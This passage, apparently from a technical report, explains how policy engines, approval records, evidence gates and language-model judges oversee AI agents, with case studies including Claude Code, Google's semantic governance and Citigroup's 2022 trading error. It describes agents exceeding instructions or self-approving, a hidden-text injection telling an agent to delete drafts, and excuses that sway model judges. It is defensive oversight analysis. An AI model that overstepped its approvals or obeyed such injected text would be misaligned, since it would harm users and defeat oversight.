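A policy engine can require a person's approval before an action, but it can only check the record of that approval. The simplest record is a yes-or-no field. In the shop that requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, "approved: yes" would let a $700 refund through. The field doesn't show who approved the refund, what amount they approved or whether they had the authority to do so. If the agent can write to the field, it can mark its own refund as approved.

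### What an approval record has to contain

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | A manager's staff number, confirmed by login | The agent or a colleague fills in the field |
| Authority | Refunds up to $1,000 | A trainee approves a refund that only a manager may approve |
| Exact action | $700 for order 12345, to the original card | The agent changes the amount or the recipient |
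| Expiry | 5 p.m. today, one use | The agent uses last month's approval again |
| Rule version | Refund rules, version 8 | An approval outlives the rules under which the manager gave it |

The organisation also has to decide when the approver must hold the authority to approve. If a manager approves a refund at noon and leaves the company at one, the engine needs a rule for whether the agent may still send the refund at two.

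Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a system that checks the actions of business agents and issues a certificate explaining each decision. They warn against treating the certificate as a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. Permission to act has to stay tied to the live request, the identity behind it and the rules in force.

Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, the company behind the acne pilot, is an approval that contains most of these fields, including named parties, a fixed term and a defined scope. The company still needs any permits that other authorities require.

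If a new law affects the Utah Office of AI Policy agreement, the office may require an amendment, and the old terms stay in force until the parties sign it. If they cannot agree on one, the agreement ends on the day the new law took effect or the day they agree that no amendment is possible, whichever is later. A program could therefore shut the service down too early by cancelling every approval as soon as the rules change, or keep it running too long by ignoring rule versions.

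### When the action changes after approval

Suppose a manager approves a $700 refund for order 12345 to the customer's card, and the agent then generates a tool call with a different account number. A check that only confirms that order 12345 was approved would let the refund through. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, because the facts change between the check and the action.

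The usual remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. The software hashes the complete tool call when the manager approves it. The enforcement point hashes the call again just before the action and refuses it if the two hashes differ. A simpler design stores the approved call and runs that copy, so the agent cannot rewrite it.

A hash protects only the data it covers. If the manager approves a call to "publish the latest version", the code can change after the approval without changing the call. The approval therefore has to identify a specific version of the code. FORGE's rule similarly accepts a security scan only if it came after the last edit.

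Vague consent can cause the same problem even if nothing changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a language model reviews the coding agent's actions in place of the user. In one incident, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. The reviewing model missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated an earlier remark or approval as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A policy engine that compares the fields of an approval with the fields of a tool call doesn't have to interpret such remarks.

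### One person in two roles

Many organisations require two people to agree to a risky action, a practice known as the four-eyes principle. A check that compares roles can fail to enforce it. Suppose a payment needs one approval from the finance department and one from a manager. A finance manager has both roles and could supply both approvals. The engine should instead count people:

number of different people who approved, not counting the requester ≥ 2

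When an agent makes a request, the engine also has to identify and record the person behind it. Otherwise, if an employee asks an agent to make a payment and then approves it, the log may name the agent as requester and the employee as approver, although the employee did both. An agent working under a manager's login could also register the manager's approval through its own tool calls, so approvals should go through a channel the agent cannot use, such as a prompt on the manager's phone.

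Counting reviewers doesn't show that they judged independently. In the first stage of the Utah pilot, a program can confirm that the two physicians' licence numbers differ and hide each physician's answer until both have replied, but it can't detect that one skimmed the case because a colleague was also reviewing it.

### VeriWeave's evidence gates

Evidence can show that the preparations for an action are complete, while an approval shows that a responsible person has accepted the action. VeriWeave treats the two separately. If an agent asks to release new software and submits an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the release, VeriWeave still sends the request to a person.

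An *evidence gate* is a requirement that specified, valid evidence be present before the system allows an action automatically. VeriWeave's gates work as follows:

1. The agent submits a structured request that states who is acting, the operation, the resource, the purpose, the context, the evidence and the time.
2. The engine finds the rules that match. Each rule has a decision (allow, review or deny) and may list the types of evidence it requires.
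3. A small statistical model scores each piece of evidence on features such as the authority of its source, whether it is current, whether it has a valid signature and whether it contradicts other evidence.
4. The engine accepts evidence whose score reaches a threshold, which was 0.76 in the tests.
5. The gate opens only if the engine has accepted at least one item of every required type.

The gates are *typed*, so quantity cannot make up for a missing document. Ten weak documents do not replace one required change ticket.

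The engine then combines the gate with the rules. Let *D* mean that at least one matching rule says deny, *R* that at least one says review, *M* that at least one rule matches, and *G* that all the required evidence is in place. The decision is:

deny = *D*

review = ¬*D* ∧ (*R* ∨ ¬*G* ∨ ¬*M*)

allow = ¬*D* ∧ ¬*R* ∧ *G* ∧ *M*

Deny takes precedence over review, and review over allow, whatever the order of the rules. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran examples of each outcome through the working service:

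| Request | *D* | *R* | *M* | *G* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an internal document, with a current signed policy reference | No | No | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| The same read, with an outdated reference | No | No | Yes | No | Review |
| Release software, with all documents in order | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Review |
| Send secret data outside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either | Deny |
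| An action that no rule covers | No | No | No | Either | Review |

The last row sends unknown actions to a person, whereas Cedar denies them by default. Human review avoids blocking legitimate work that the rule writer didn't foresee, but somebody has to spend time on each action. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend extending the rules to cover any kind of action that keeps coming up for review.

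The formula has no term for a completed approval. If a manager approves the software release and the agent submits it again, the same review rule matches and the decision is "review" again. An implementation needs another step that checks the approval record and allows only that action.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also state that removing evidence can never turn another decision into "allow", so an agent gains nothing by leaving evidence out. This seems true of evidence that supports an action but not of evidence against it. Suppose an agent has one report of a passed test and one of a failed test. The engine should send the request to review if it receives both, because they contradict each other, but it may find nothing wrong if the agent submits only the report of the passed test. To prevent this, the engine has to fetch the complete test record itself instead of relying on what the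 agent submits.

### What the 60,000 test cases measured

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested VeriWeave on 60,000 synthetic cases, in 30 runs of 2,000. The cases came from five areas, including health care and financial services. Some contained attacks, such as forged signatures, outdated documents, large volumes of irrelevant evidence or a request to apply an older version of the rules.

VeriWeave made the right decision in 98.9 percent of cases and allowed no actions that it should have refused or sent for review (false allows). Ordinary role-based access control, which checks only what a user's role permits, was right in 59 percent of cases and had a false-allow rate of 51 percent.

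The researchers then removed one control at a time. The table shows false allows as a share of all cases and attack success as the share of attacks that got a forbidden or reviewable action allowed.

| Control removed | Accuracy | False allows | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.88% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidence gate | 71.27% | 28.73% | 57.15% |
| Precedence of deny | 76.75% | 21.15% | 0% |
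| Review of unknown actions | 86.04% | 12.84% | 14.27% |
| Human review rules | 89.98% | 8.90% | 0% |
| Use of the rule version in force at the time | 91.55% | 6.65% | 0% |
| Check for contradictions | 98.80% | 0.08% | 0.67% |

These results are weaker evidence than they look because, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge, the answer key encodes the same rules for evidence and review that VeriWeave enforces. If the correct answer for a case without a change ticket is to send it to review, a system built to do that will score well, whether or not the ticket makes anybody safer. Role-based access control was bound to do badly because it cannot express a requirement for evidence. The test lacks an independent standard like the company disclosures that Bae used.

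The order of the controls in the table also depends on the mix of cases. The 28.73 percent figure shows that more than a quarter of the cases depended on evidence, a proportion the researchers chose when they designed the generator. An organisation whose agents seldom need documents would lose much less by removing the gate. The table is still useful as a test of the software because it shows that each control handles cases the others miss.

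The gate probably accounts for most of VeriWeave's errors. Without it, accuracy and false allows add up to exactly 100 percent, so every error was a false allow. The full system made about 670 errors, none of them false allows, and these errors disappear when the gate is removed. The most likely explanation is that the gate rejected some good evidence and caused needless reviews. Its score ranked good evidence above bad about 98 percent of the time, but it estimated probability poorly, with an average error of about 23 percentage points, so a score of 0.76 doesn't mean a document has a 76 percent chance of being sound.

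### The Utah pilot's stages as a rule

The Utah pilot combines approvals, evidence and a count of patients. The rule below is an illustration, not the company's software. It follows the stages in the company's announcement, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), and would apply alongside the rules on age and permitted treatments.

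```
if patient_number <= 100:
    if two different physicians approved this exact prescription:
        allow
    else:
        review
else if patient_number <= 500 and stage_2_open:
    allow, and have a physician review the case within a week
else if patient_number > 500 and stage_3_open:
    allow, and add the case to the monthly 10% sample
else:
    review
```

The patient number alone doesn't settle the stage, because the pilot must also meet its targets before it moves on. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. All these conditions are typed evidence requirements in VeriWeave's sense, so a good agreement score can't replace a missing letter from the state:

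stage_2_open = state approval ∧ agreement ≥ 95% ∧ no serious events ∧ stage 1 lasted ≥ 4 weeks

The condition for the third stage has the same form, with eight weeks of stage 2. Patients 100, 101 and 501 then produce these results:

| Patient | Records on file | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One physician's approval | Review |
| 100 | Two physicians' approvals | Allow |
| 101 | All requirements for stage 2 | Allow, with a physician's review within a week |
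| 101 | 95% agreement, but no state approval | Review |
| 501 | All requirements for stage 3 | Allow, with later review if the case is sampled, is escalated or involves a side effect |
| 501 | Requirements for stage 2 only | Review |

If the system changes patient 100's treatment after the first physician has approved it, that approval no longer counts, and both physicians have to look at the new prescription.

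Writing the rule exposes several questions the announcement leaves open. The second stage "will include up to 500 patients", which could mean 500 in total or 500 in that stage. The rule assumes a total, but if the limit applies only to the second stage, patient 501 would still be in it. If patient 40 returns for another prescription after the third stage has begun, the rule would still require two physicians. A serious adverse event in patient 300 might return the pilot to the first stage or only delay the third. The announcement also doesn't say whether two physicians could approve patient 101 while the company waits for the state's permission. The state and the company would have to answer these questions before anyone could rely on the code.

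### How carefully people approve

Even a perfect approval record shows only that somebody agreed, and there is good evidence that people often agree without much thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93 percent. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they examine some kinds of request more closely than others. They may also reject a plan as a matter of taste, so comparing the two rates doesn't directly measure care.

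In an experiment that gives more direct evidence, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

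Anthropic used the results to justify replacing these requests with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and developers at work might be more careful. The fall from 17 to 5 percent could be explained by fatigue, but testers who reached 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Still, real developers would have to be several times more careful than these testers for their approval to give strong protection.

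Research in other fields suggests the same. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of them. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Dangerous requests from an agent are probably rare too, which would make them easier to miss.

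The number of reviews adds to the problem. If a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and 3 percent need review, at four minutes each the reviews take 20 hours a day. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that teams with too many reviews may bypass the gate or approve mechanically. Of 150 legal test cases, their own system sent 30 to review that two human annotators would have allowed.

Claude Code users have found ways to avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62 percent had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Many users had also written a standing permission to run any program in a language such as Python. In practice this approves almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can.

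### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A trading error at Citigroup's London subsidiary in 2022 shows how a chain of warnings and confirmations can fail. No AI agent was involved, but like an enforcement point, the trading software held an order, compared it with limits and prompted a person to decide whether to continue.

On 2 May, a public holiday in Britain, a trader who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked one field that should have shown the value, but a price feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of the index price of about $7,684. The field showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected, so the trader carried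 on.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible. Some were *hard blocks*, which cancel an order and can't be overridden, and the others were *soft blocks*, which a trader can dismiss. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without scrolling down. The soft block on the basket's total value could have revealed the mistake, but without market data it displayed a message that the value couldn't be found. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

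| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| Intended basket | $58 million |
| Basket entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader's confirmation | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by the algorithm's own controls | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

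The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4 percent in a European share index, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after entering them. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and its replacements didn't act on 284 alerts. Another team sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after the cancellation. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a further £33.9 million, and its *Final Notice* (2024) criticised warnings that traders could easily click through.

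Fatigue is only part of the explanation. The trader was confirming their own order, the screen showed a wrong value, and the useful warnings were buried among hundreds of others. Citigroup would have had a record of an authorised person twice confirming an order they didn't know they had placed.

### Fewer requests, hard blocks and second approvers

An organisation can reserve human approval for actions where a person's judgement matters. Kaptein and colleagues treat this approval as a step that a policy invokes. The policy has to determine when to ask, what to show the reviewer and what the approval permits. The reviewer should see the agent's relevant earlier actions, because an attacker may lead the agent to the approval request through a series of harmless-looking steps.

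If a manager has to approve the exact amount and recipient of every refund, the number of requests rises and the manager may stop reading them. A bounded approval is a reasonable compromise. For example, the manager could approve up to 20 refunds of at most $700 each, for a fixed list of orders, until Friday. The engine would then check each refund against those bounds and count how many the agent has used. The manager gives up control of the exact amount of each refund but makes a single decision that deserves some attention.

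An organisation can also measure how well its reviewers work. It could occasionally insert a harmless test request that a careful reviewer would refuse, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest tracking needless reviews, waiting times and each reviewer's workload.

For actions that nobody should normally approve, a hard block is more reliable than a warning. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but its London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the incident, with a limit of $4 billion. That limit is almost 70 times the value of the intended trade, so smaller mistakes could still get past it. However, Citigroup also cut the limit for each stock in the basket from $2 billion to $250 million.

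The term "hard deny" has a looser meaning in Claude Code's automated mode. It covers actions such as sending secrets outside the company, and a user who wants to go ahead must leave the mode or run the command personally. But a language model decides whether an action belongs to that category and could let one through by mistake, a weakness that a fixed limit on an amount doesn't have.

A second approver helps with errors that the first person cannot see. After a separate trading loss in 2018, Citigroup told the Prudential Regulation Authority that orders without a price limit would need advance approval from a senior head of desk. This remedy didn't address basket size, which was the problem four years later.

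Adding a second person who clicks through the same window helps less than one might expect. If each of two approvers has a 13.6 percent chance of catching a dangerous command, as in Anthropic's experiment, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.864², or about 25 percent, and it is lower if both tend to miss the same things. A better design gives the second person a different task. At Citigroup, a colleague could have entered the intended value of the basket from the client's instructions, without seeing the first trader's screen. The software would then have compared $58 million with $444 billion and stopped the order, even if neither person had read the warnings.

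## Using a language model to judge compliance

A hard block could have stopped Citigroup's basket because the software only had to compare two numbers. Other conditions depend on what a message means. If a company forbids staff to disclose financial results before publication, a program can search outgoing e-mails for "quarterly results", but it would miss "we'll beat last year's revenue by a tenth". Some conditions depend on what the user wanted. Deleting a folder may be fine if the user asked for it, but an attack if the instruction came from a web page.

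For such conditions an organisation can use a *model judge*, a language model that decides whether a proposed action complies with rules written in ordinary language. The judge runs for every action, unlike a model that drafts encoded rules once for a policy engine to apply.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google launched a product of this kind, called semantic governance policies, as a preview on 20 November 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action*. The design comes from Contextual Agent Security, a project by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, as UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports. An administrator writes the rules in plain English, and the system gives them to the judge as written, without translating them into a policy language. Google Cloud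 describes the process in its documentation:

1. The agent sends its model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of tools. A token identifies the agent.
2. The model's response contains a proposed tool call. Google's Agent Gateway intercepts the response before it reaches the agent.
3. The gateway looks up the rules for this agent and sends them to the policy engine, together with the proposed call and the chat history.
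4. A language model in the engine checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules.
5. If the call passes both checks, the response continues to the agent unchanged. If it fails either, the engine replaces it with a denial message.
6. The engine logs the verdict and a written rationale.

AWS's gateway holds a tool call on its way from the agent to the tool. Google's gateway removes the call earlier, before the agent's software receives it. But the judge evaluates only calls proposed in a model's response, so it would not check actions that the agent's own code starts. An operator must also list the address patterns of every model service the agents use. If one is missing, the engine returns no verdict on calls from that service.

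### Three calls by a finance agent

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of the product, a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send e-mail and delete drafts. The agent has one policy, which is that the quarter's results may be sent only to example.com addresses until the earnings release.

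| Proposed call | Did the user ask for it? | Does the policy permit it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail the results to the company's controller | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| E-mail them to an outside investor, with a copy to the employee's personal Gmail | Yes | No | Deny |
| Delete the drafts in the Forecasts folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | No | The policy doesn't mention deletion | Deny |

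A Cedar rule could check the recipients' addresses just as well as a model could. The company needs a model only to judge whether an e-mail contains unreleased results. It could do without the model by blocking all external e-mail until the release, but then the agent couldn't e-mail an investor to arrange a meeting.

The policy includes the clause "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority" because a model judge reads the conversation, and a persuasive excuse there might change its verdict. A policy writer has to anticipate such excuses. A Cedar rule that tests an address needs no such clause, because the engine never evaluates the excuse.

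### What the judge has to be told

Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, described the product's limits in the announcement that Pogorelec quotes. Verdicts may vary because the judge is probabilistic, so Sehrawat recommends testing it in dry run mode, which works like AWS's log-only mode, and using other controls alongside it. The engine also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which reach the agent piece by piece while the model is still generating them. Developers often use streaming to make an agent feel faster, and would have to turn streaming off.

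The judge also needs the relevant facts. Sehrawat advises putting the earnings date in the agent's instructions, because the judge works from those instructions, the conversation and the policies. If the company postponed its earnings release by a week and nobody updated the date, the judge could approve sending investors an e-mail a week early.

Approvals are a more serious case. In an example from Google Cloud's guidance for policy writers, a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. The engine denies the first attempt because the conversation contains no approval. The user then writes that a named vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the engine allows the campaign without anyone checking with the vice president. The conversation shows only that the user claims to have approval, which is about as weak as evidence as the "approved: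 yes" field that an agent can fill in itself. Anthropic's reviewing model for Claude Code had a similar weakness when it treated earlier remarks as consent.

The same guidance warns that a model does better with hard numbers than with words like "reasonable" or "expensive", and recommends limits such as $50 per credit or 72 hours per server. The advice is sensible, but it weakens the case for using a judge, because a fixed rule can enforce a $50 limit exactly and with less computation. In a sample log entry from Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the judge processed 1,859 tokens (the small units into which models divide text) to approve one refund.

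Faisal reports that Google plans to publish a test on AgentDojo, the benchmark Palumbo and colleagues used to measure FORGE. The finance example shows what the judge is for but includes no error rate.

### Policy-as-Prompt

Google's customers write their rules by hand, but Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, had language models extract rules from a company's design documents and source code. They tested the method on two internal applications, one for human resources (HR) and one for a security operations centre, where staff investigate possible attacks.

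A model first finds sentences that state a rule and sorts them into permitted inputs, forbidden inputs, permitted outputs and forbidden outputs. Another model checks each rule, and the system attaches examples from the documents. The result, called a policy tree, becomes two prompts, one for an input judge and one for an output judge. Security engineers approve the prompts, reject them or ask for changes.

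At run time, the judge labels a message as inside or outside the application's permitted domain and gives a short reason. By default, ordinary code then allows messages inside the domain and blocks those outside. It can also raise an alert for an attack. For example, the HR application allows "Update my address on Workday" but blocks "My address is 21 Victoria St" because it contains personal data.

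Extraction worked poorly. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53 percent of the rules that security engineers had written for the HR application and only 19 percent of those for the security centre. No other model in the results found more than 18 percent. An engineer reviewing the extracted rules has to notice which ones are missing, which is harder than correcting mistakes in the rules the model found.

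The judges were then tested with 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application:

| Judge | HR inputs | HR outputs | Security inputs | Security outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemma-1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

The smallest model was right less than half the time, which is worse than choosing between the two labels at random. The guardrail lets a forbidden message through if the judge mislabels it, so Kholkar and Ahuja's term "default-deny" doesn't fit it well. Their description of GPT-4o's accuracy as highly effective for a first line of defence doesn't fit well either, because the accuracy figures don't separate those errors from needless blocks, which matter much less. All three models are old or very small, and a current model would probably do considerably better.

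### The 150 legal cases

A newer comparison is much more favourable to model judges. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built 150 scenarios from EU and Austrian law, split equally among public administration, company IT, and data and AI governance. Two people labelled every scenario independently, without seeing any system's answer. They agreed on all 150, labelling 80 as allow, 20 as review and 50 as deny.

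The researchers compared these labels with decisions by Google's Gemma 4 31B, an openly available model, and by three deterministic engines: VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar. Gemma received the facts of each case and summaries of the official sources. OPA and Cedar received the facts as structured fields and equivalent versions of the rules.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Each deterministic engine |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the human labels | 146 (97.3%) | 120 (80%) |
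| Allowable actions sent to review | 1 of 80 | 30 of 80 |
| Forbidden actions sent to review | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| False allows | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

The three engines scored the same because they applied the same policy, so the table tests that policy only once. The policy was deliberately cautious. Before the human review, the researchers had given the cases provisional labels, which also differed from the human labels on 30 cases, always by choosing review where the annotators chose allow. The 30 needless reviews therefore reflect a disagreement between the people who wrote the policy and two annotators. A less cautious policy running on the same engines could have released those cases, so the results do not show that models judge legal cases better than fixed rules do.

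The cases were also probably easier than real ones. The researchers constructed them and supplied the relevant facts. The two annotators never disagreed, and they rated their confidence at 4.87 out of 5 on average. The lawyers who encoded the Australian Copyright Act agreed with each other much less.

The absence of false allows is reassuring but rests on only 70 cases. If the true rate were 4.2 percent, a system would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 70 cases without one:

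(1 − 0.042)⁷⁰ ≈ 0.05

The 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 4 percent. If a company's agents proposed 1,000 actions a day that should be stopped, a judge at that bound would let through about 40 of them. The bound applies only to cases like those in the test, and an attacker would look for different ones. The bound matters less for the deterministic engines, because a solver can search the rules for requests they wrongly permit.

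Gemma's three errors on forbidden actions are safe only if the reviewer pays attention. A reviewer who approves mechanically, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did, would allow the forbidden actions.

### How consistent the verdicts are

A judge's accuracy on one run doesn't show whether it would give the same verdict again. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* by keeping the record of an agent's actions fixed and changing the wording of the policy. They used four small commercial models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

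Some rewrites kept the policy's meaning but changed the grammar, replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators confirmed that these versions were equivalent. The researchers also ran the same prompt three times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that rate.

Rewrites with the same meaning changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the chance rate. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect for three of the four models.

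Weng and colleagues also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which changed 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". That was several times the effect of any cosmetic rewrite, so for this switch their figures don't support their conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. The figures better support the finding that judges follow the policy, but that its wording also affects a minority of verdicts that it shouldn't.

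Between 18 and 43 percent of the verdict changes under equivalent rewrites were in cases that human annotators had found clear. The overall rates probably exaggerate the problem for everyday use, because the researchers filled half of their main sample with ambiguous cases, which make up only about a tenth of the benchmark it came from. Equivalent rewrites had no effect beyond chance on a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, although 31 percent of its verdict changes were still in clear cases.

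A common way to reduce random variation is to set the model's *temperature* to zero, so that it always chooses the most probable next token. This helps but doesn't make a judge deterministic, partly because the provider's computers may process the same request slightly differently each time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two older OpenAI models chose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 percent of a model's choices differed from its most common choice for that question. When Yagubyan repeated the test at temperature zero, the choices varied less but were still not fully consistent.

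Those questions deliberately compared good answers that were close in quality, so verdicts on clear policy breaches should vary less. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority of all 50. An operator could run the judge 11 times before each payment, at 11 times the cost, but voting doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time.

### What an auditor can do with a verdict

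An auditor who doubts a Cedar decision can run the same request against the same rules and will get the same answer. The auditor can also change one fact and see whether the decision changes. To rerun a case with a model judge, the auditor needs the exact model version, settings, policy text, tool descriptions and conversation, and may still get a different verdict. If the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can rerun the case.

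The sample log entry in Google Cloud's documentation contains the verdict, the rationale and the number of tokens, but not the policy text, the conversation or the judge's model version. An operator who wants to reconstruct decisions would have to keep these separately. The rationale can reveal that the judge misread a rule, but the model can also generate a plausible rationale for a wrong verdict, and an auditor can't check the rationale line by line like a derivation.

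The auditor can instead treat the judge like a human reviewer and measure its errors on cases with known answers. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-allow rate is below 1 percent, the judge must be tested on about 300 cases that should be stopped and allow none of them. The operator should repeat the test whenever the model or the policy's wording changes, since even a rewrite that keeps the policy's meaning can alter verdicts. Weng and colleagues propose a standard report for such tests, the Judge Card, which states the model version, the settings and date of the test, and how the judge responded to each kind of rewrite.

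This burden reduces the main advantage of a model judge, which is that a compliance officer can change a rule in plain English without waiting for a programmer. The officer can make the change in minutes but needs a test set to find out what it did. For a Cedar rule, a solver can list the newly permitted requests at once. However, a reproducible method can still be unlawful, as Robodebt's averaging was.

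### Letting a model classify and a fixed rule decide

An organisation can confine the model to the part of a condition that needs it. In the finance example, the model could answer only whether an e-mail contains financial results. Ordinary code would do the rest:

deny = *C* ∧ *B* ∧ *E*

Here *C* means the model has labelled the e-mail as containing results, *B* means the company's calendar shows that the results haven't been released yet, and *E* means at least one recipient is outside the company. A user can't change the date or the recipients by pleading urgency. The code needs to call the model only for external e-mails before the release, and an auditor can recompute the decision from the recorded label.

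The label can still be wrong, and the rule will then act on the wrong label. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues argue that models may classify requests, find evidence and explain decisions, as long as deterministic controls validate the output before anyone relies on it. Such controls can confirm that a label is one of the permitted values, but not that an e-mail labelled as containing no results contains none. The company could let the model answer "unsure" and send those e-mails to a person. Policy-as-Prompt also separates the label from the action, but the separation helps less there because the label, "inside" or "outside", already determines the decision.

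Designers also have to choose whether a judge may only add restrictions or may also lift them. Google recommends its judge as an extra layer on top of fixed permissions, so an action needs both:

allow = fixed rules allow ∧ judge allows

In this arrangement, a wrong verdict can block useful work or miss a breach, but it can't give the agent a permission that the fixed rules withhold. An operator can therefore add the judge without weakening the existing controls, as long as nobody relaxes them because the judge is there.

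A judge allowed to lift restrictions could save reviewers more time. In the 150 legal cases, the deterministic engines sent 50 actions to review, and the annotators would have allowed 30 of them. At most one of Gemma's known errors was among those 50. If Gemma had decided only those cases and the engines had kept their own decisions to allow or deny the rest, the combination would have matched the annotators on at least 149 of the 150 cases.

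That result rests on only 20 actions that needed a person, out of 50 tested. With no errors in 20 cases, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of such actions wrongly released is about 14 percent. A company trying this could start with actions that are easy to reverse, such as internal drafts, and have people check a sample of what the judge releases. It should keep a person in charge of payments and disclosures until it has tested the judge on several hundred of its own cases.

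## What a check at the moment of action cannot establish

Fixed rules and model judges both assess one proposed action at a time, using the facts available before it happens. Some conditions can't be broken down into checks of this kind, partly for mathematical reasons that computer scientists worked out long before companies had AI agents.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it if the next step would break a rule. A monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

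- It applies to each run of the program separately, without comparing runs.
- Once a run has broken it, nothing that happens later can repair the breach.
- Every breach becomes certain after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are *safety properties*, which state that a particular bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program if the program tries to send a message. The rule against e-mailing suppliers after reading the customer database has the same form.

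A check at the moment of action cannot guarantee that a customer receives a service. A monitor can prevent a seller's software from doing anything except serve a customer who has paid, but the software may stop before it does so.

### Monitors that can hold back or add actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the monitor so that it can also suppress an action the program attempts or insert one the program did not attempt.

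One example is a rule that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce this rule. The program's first action breaks the rule until an audit follows. Halting the program at that point would stop a run that might have complied, but letting it continue risks a run that never includes an audit. A more powerful monitor holds the actions back, reports to the program that they succeeded, and releases them together once the audit occurs, much as a database processes transactions.

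Holding actions back works only if nobody outside has to respond in the meantime. An agent can't receive a reply to an e-mail that the monitor is holding, and nobody can unsend the e-mail once it has gone. The method also needs moments when no requirement is outstanding. Suppose a program must eventually close every account it opens, but always opens the next account before closing the previous one. It does close every account, but at least one is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions.

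### "Eventually" and "within 30 days"

If a company must delete a customer's data "eventually", it can never be shown to have breached that duty, because even after ten years it could still delete the data tomorrow. A duty to delete the data within 30 days has a definite moment of breach, so it is a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the program still cannot enforce it. As Schneider pointed out for limits on waiting time, time keeps passing after a program is halted. If the monitor halts the program on day 29 and the data has not been deleted, the company will still be in breach on day 31.

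The company needs a monitor that can delete the data itself. Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design*, describe a program called EnfGuard that does this. The developers specify which events it can observe, which it can suppress and which it can cause. The deletion rule, adapted from the GDPR, has this form:

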